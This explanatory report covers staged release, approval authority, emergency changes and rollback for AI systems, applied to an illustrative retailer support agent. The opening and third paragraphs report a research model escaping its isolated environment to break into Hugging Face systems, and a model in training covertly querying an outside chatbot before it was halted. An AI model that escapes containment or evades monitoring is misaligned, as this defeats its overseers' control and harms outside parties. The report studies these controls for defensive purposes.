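OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The three stages appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The details below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

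During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, the company tests for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work. Public release requires more safety tests. For the most capable models, these include outside testing and a review of warnings from staff use. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may pause training or withhold the model.

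OpenAI treats staff use as a large increase in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, even though staff use involves few people and is usually the cautious step. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of risk for an agent with powerful tools. The retailer could stage its refund tool by spending limit instead of audience, releasing it to all customers with a very low limit and raising the limit at each stage.

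OpenAI also built a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September 2026, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A fast shutdown system is of little use if staff aren't sure who may use it, so the retailer should give whoever is on duty authority to halt a release without calling the board.

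### Who may sign

The approver should not belong to the team that wants the change, because that team has deadlines and targets to meet. OpenAI measured the success of its April 2025 update partly by users' enthusiasm, and gave that enthusiasm as its reason for launching the update. An approver whose bonus depended on customer ratings might well have approved the launch too.

Independent reviewers also need authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The reviewers can therefore advise against a launch but can't forbid one. Even their position in the company can be hard for outsiders to establish. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reports the Financial Times' claim that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk team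 in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

Approvers should be able to refuse a change on qualitative evidence. Anyone could then block a release because they dislike its tone, and hands-on testers will sometimes be wrong, but a temporary hold deals with most of this. At the retailer, a tester who feels that something is wrong could stop a release for three working days by supplying a few example chats. The team would have to use that time to find a way to measure the problem. If the testers were still worried and the team had no good measurement, the approver would decide and write down the reasons.

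Approval also has to control what goes live. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed the review. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, OpenAI's systems require several people to approve code before it enters the branch used for deployment. The retailer's release software can block any item whose hash doesn't match the approved record. The retailer also needs a rule for updates from outside suppliers. *Statement 35* tells agencies to understand how automatic model updates could affect a live system and whether they can turn them off.

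### Emergencies and the volume of changes

OpenAI's late-night system-prompt edit was an emergency change to repair a failed normal change. It reached users faster than a rollback could, but system-prompt edits also carry risk. An OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law said the April update had itself launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The safest emergency change is usually a return to something already tested. The retailer's board can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as restoring the last baseline, switching off the refund tool or sending all chats about one subject to staff. Anything new, even one sentence in the prompt, should go through the short behaviour test first unless customers are in immediate danger. Someone should review the change the next working day, because emergency fixes otherwise tend to become permanent.

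DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in emergencies. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2007), has a separate procedure for emergency modifications. In the FCA's data, 1.5 per cent of emergency changes failed, slightly less than the average for all changes. Many emergency changes may be small repairs or reversals, so the low failure rate doesn't mean that review is useless.

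Review is harder to sustain when AI writes most of the changes. Suppose the retailer's programming agents propose 60 changes a day, and two reviewers divide them up and spend 20 minutes on each. Together they can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 12 a day. They could keep up by spending only 16 minutes on each change, and less as the agents get faster, but the standard of review would then fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Grouping changes into larger batches would reduce the number of meetings but make failures harder to trace.

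Automated review can reduce reviewers' workload. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex to run a system called Auto-Review, which sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same fault twice. The retailer should use a different model as the reviewer, reserve human reviewers for the changes its sorting rule sends to full review, and limit how many changes its agents may submit in a day.

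Some work happens too fast for anyone to review each action. OpenAI gives this as one reason for its strict isolation during training, when models take huge numbers of actions.

### What rollback can't undo

Restoring the old version stops new harm from the faulty one. The number of chats that have already gone wrong is roughly

s × c × f × t

where s is the share of chats that use the new version, c the number of chats a day, f the failure rate and t the number of days before the old version returns. With 2,000 chats a day, a 2 per cent failure rate and three days' delay, the retailer would have 120 bad chats after a full release but only six if 5 per cent of chats used the new version. Staged release matters most when the harm can't be reversed.

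A rollback doesn't reverse payments, recall emails or correct advice already given, such as telling a customer to keep using a faulty heater. For this reason, Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that some of their conversations raised safety concerns. The retailer should record which version handled each chat so that it can contact the customers affected.

The old version will also read any notes that the faulty version left in memory, such as a note that a customer "prefers not to hear safety warnings". OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Notes therefore need a version label so that staff can find and delete the ones the faulty version wrote.

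A developer that publishes a model's weights can take down the file and issue a corrected one, but it can't remove the copies that others have downloaded or the fine-tunes they have built on them. Publishing weights therefore calls for stronger evidence than offering the same model through an API, where the developer can still switch it off.

A rollback is also a change, and it can disrupt the work of people who have come to rely on the new version. For example, staff may have stopped checking refunds themselves, or customers may have got used to its style of answer.

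The old version may have its own faults or be out of date. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. If the retailer withdraws its new fine-tune after the return period has changed, the old one will give customers the outdated period of 60 days. To roll back safely, the retailer would then have to send questions about returns to staff until the agent can answer them correctly.

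### The three requests from evidence to rollback

The retailer tests all three requests together but releases them one at a time, so staff can tell which change caused a complaint. It releases request B first because the new returns policy has a start date. The support team then retests its three-sentence limit on the new fine-tune, and the retailer releases the refund tool last. The limit in request A changed 7 per cent of decisions that should have stayed the same, so the board sends it back for rewording before any customer sees it. The details in the table are invented.

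| | A: shorter answers | B: fine-tune for 30-day returns | C: refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Full prompt diff, replayed chats, other wordings and ablations; the reworded line must change no more than 5 per cent of protected decisions | Hashes of the data and trained file, scope fixed before training, leakage below 5 per cent, no rise in misconduct or lost refusals | Code tests of every spending limit, replayed chats with and without the tool, chats involving two similar orders |
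| **Approver** | The board, after reading transcripts and hearing from a tester outside the support team | A named person outside the machine-learning team if the change fits a pre-approved plan; otherwise the board | The board, including finance and security, with a senior manager accountable for losses |
| **Stages** | Shadow running, staff chats, 5 per cent of customers for a week, 25 per cent for two weeks, everyone | Shadow running and staff chats before the policy changes; then 5 per cent of customers, with staff answering everyone else's returns questions until the full release | Drafts that staff approve, then automatic refunds up to £100 a day in total, then up to £500 a day |
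| **Reasons to halt** | A missing safety warning, or more customers asking the same question again | "30 days" appearing in answers about guarantees or deliveries | Refunds on wrong orders, or a sharp rise in blocked attempts |
| **Rollback** | Restore the last approved prompt and delete notes written under the new one | Restore LoRA file 4 and send returns questions to staff | Cancel the payment key and remove the tool's definition |
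| **What remains to repair** | Contact customers who missed a warning | Correct wrong advice and honour promises where necessary | Recover payments where possible and tell customers about promised refunds that never arrived |
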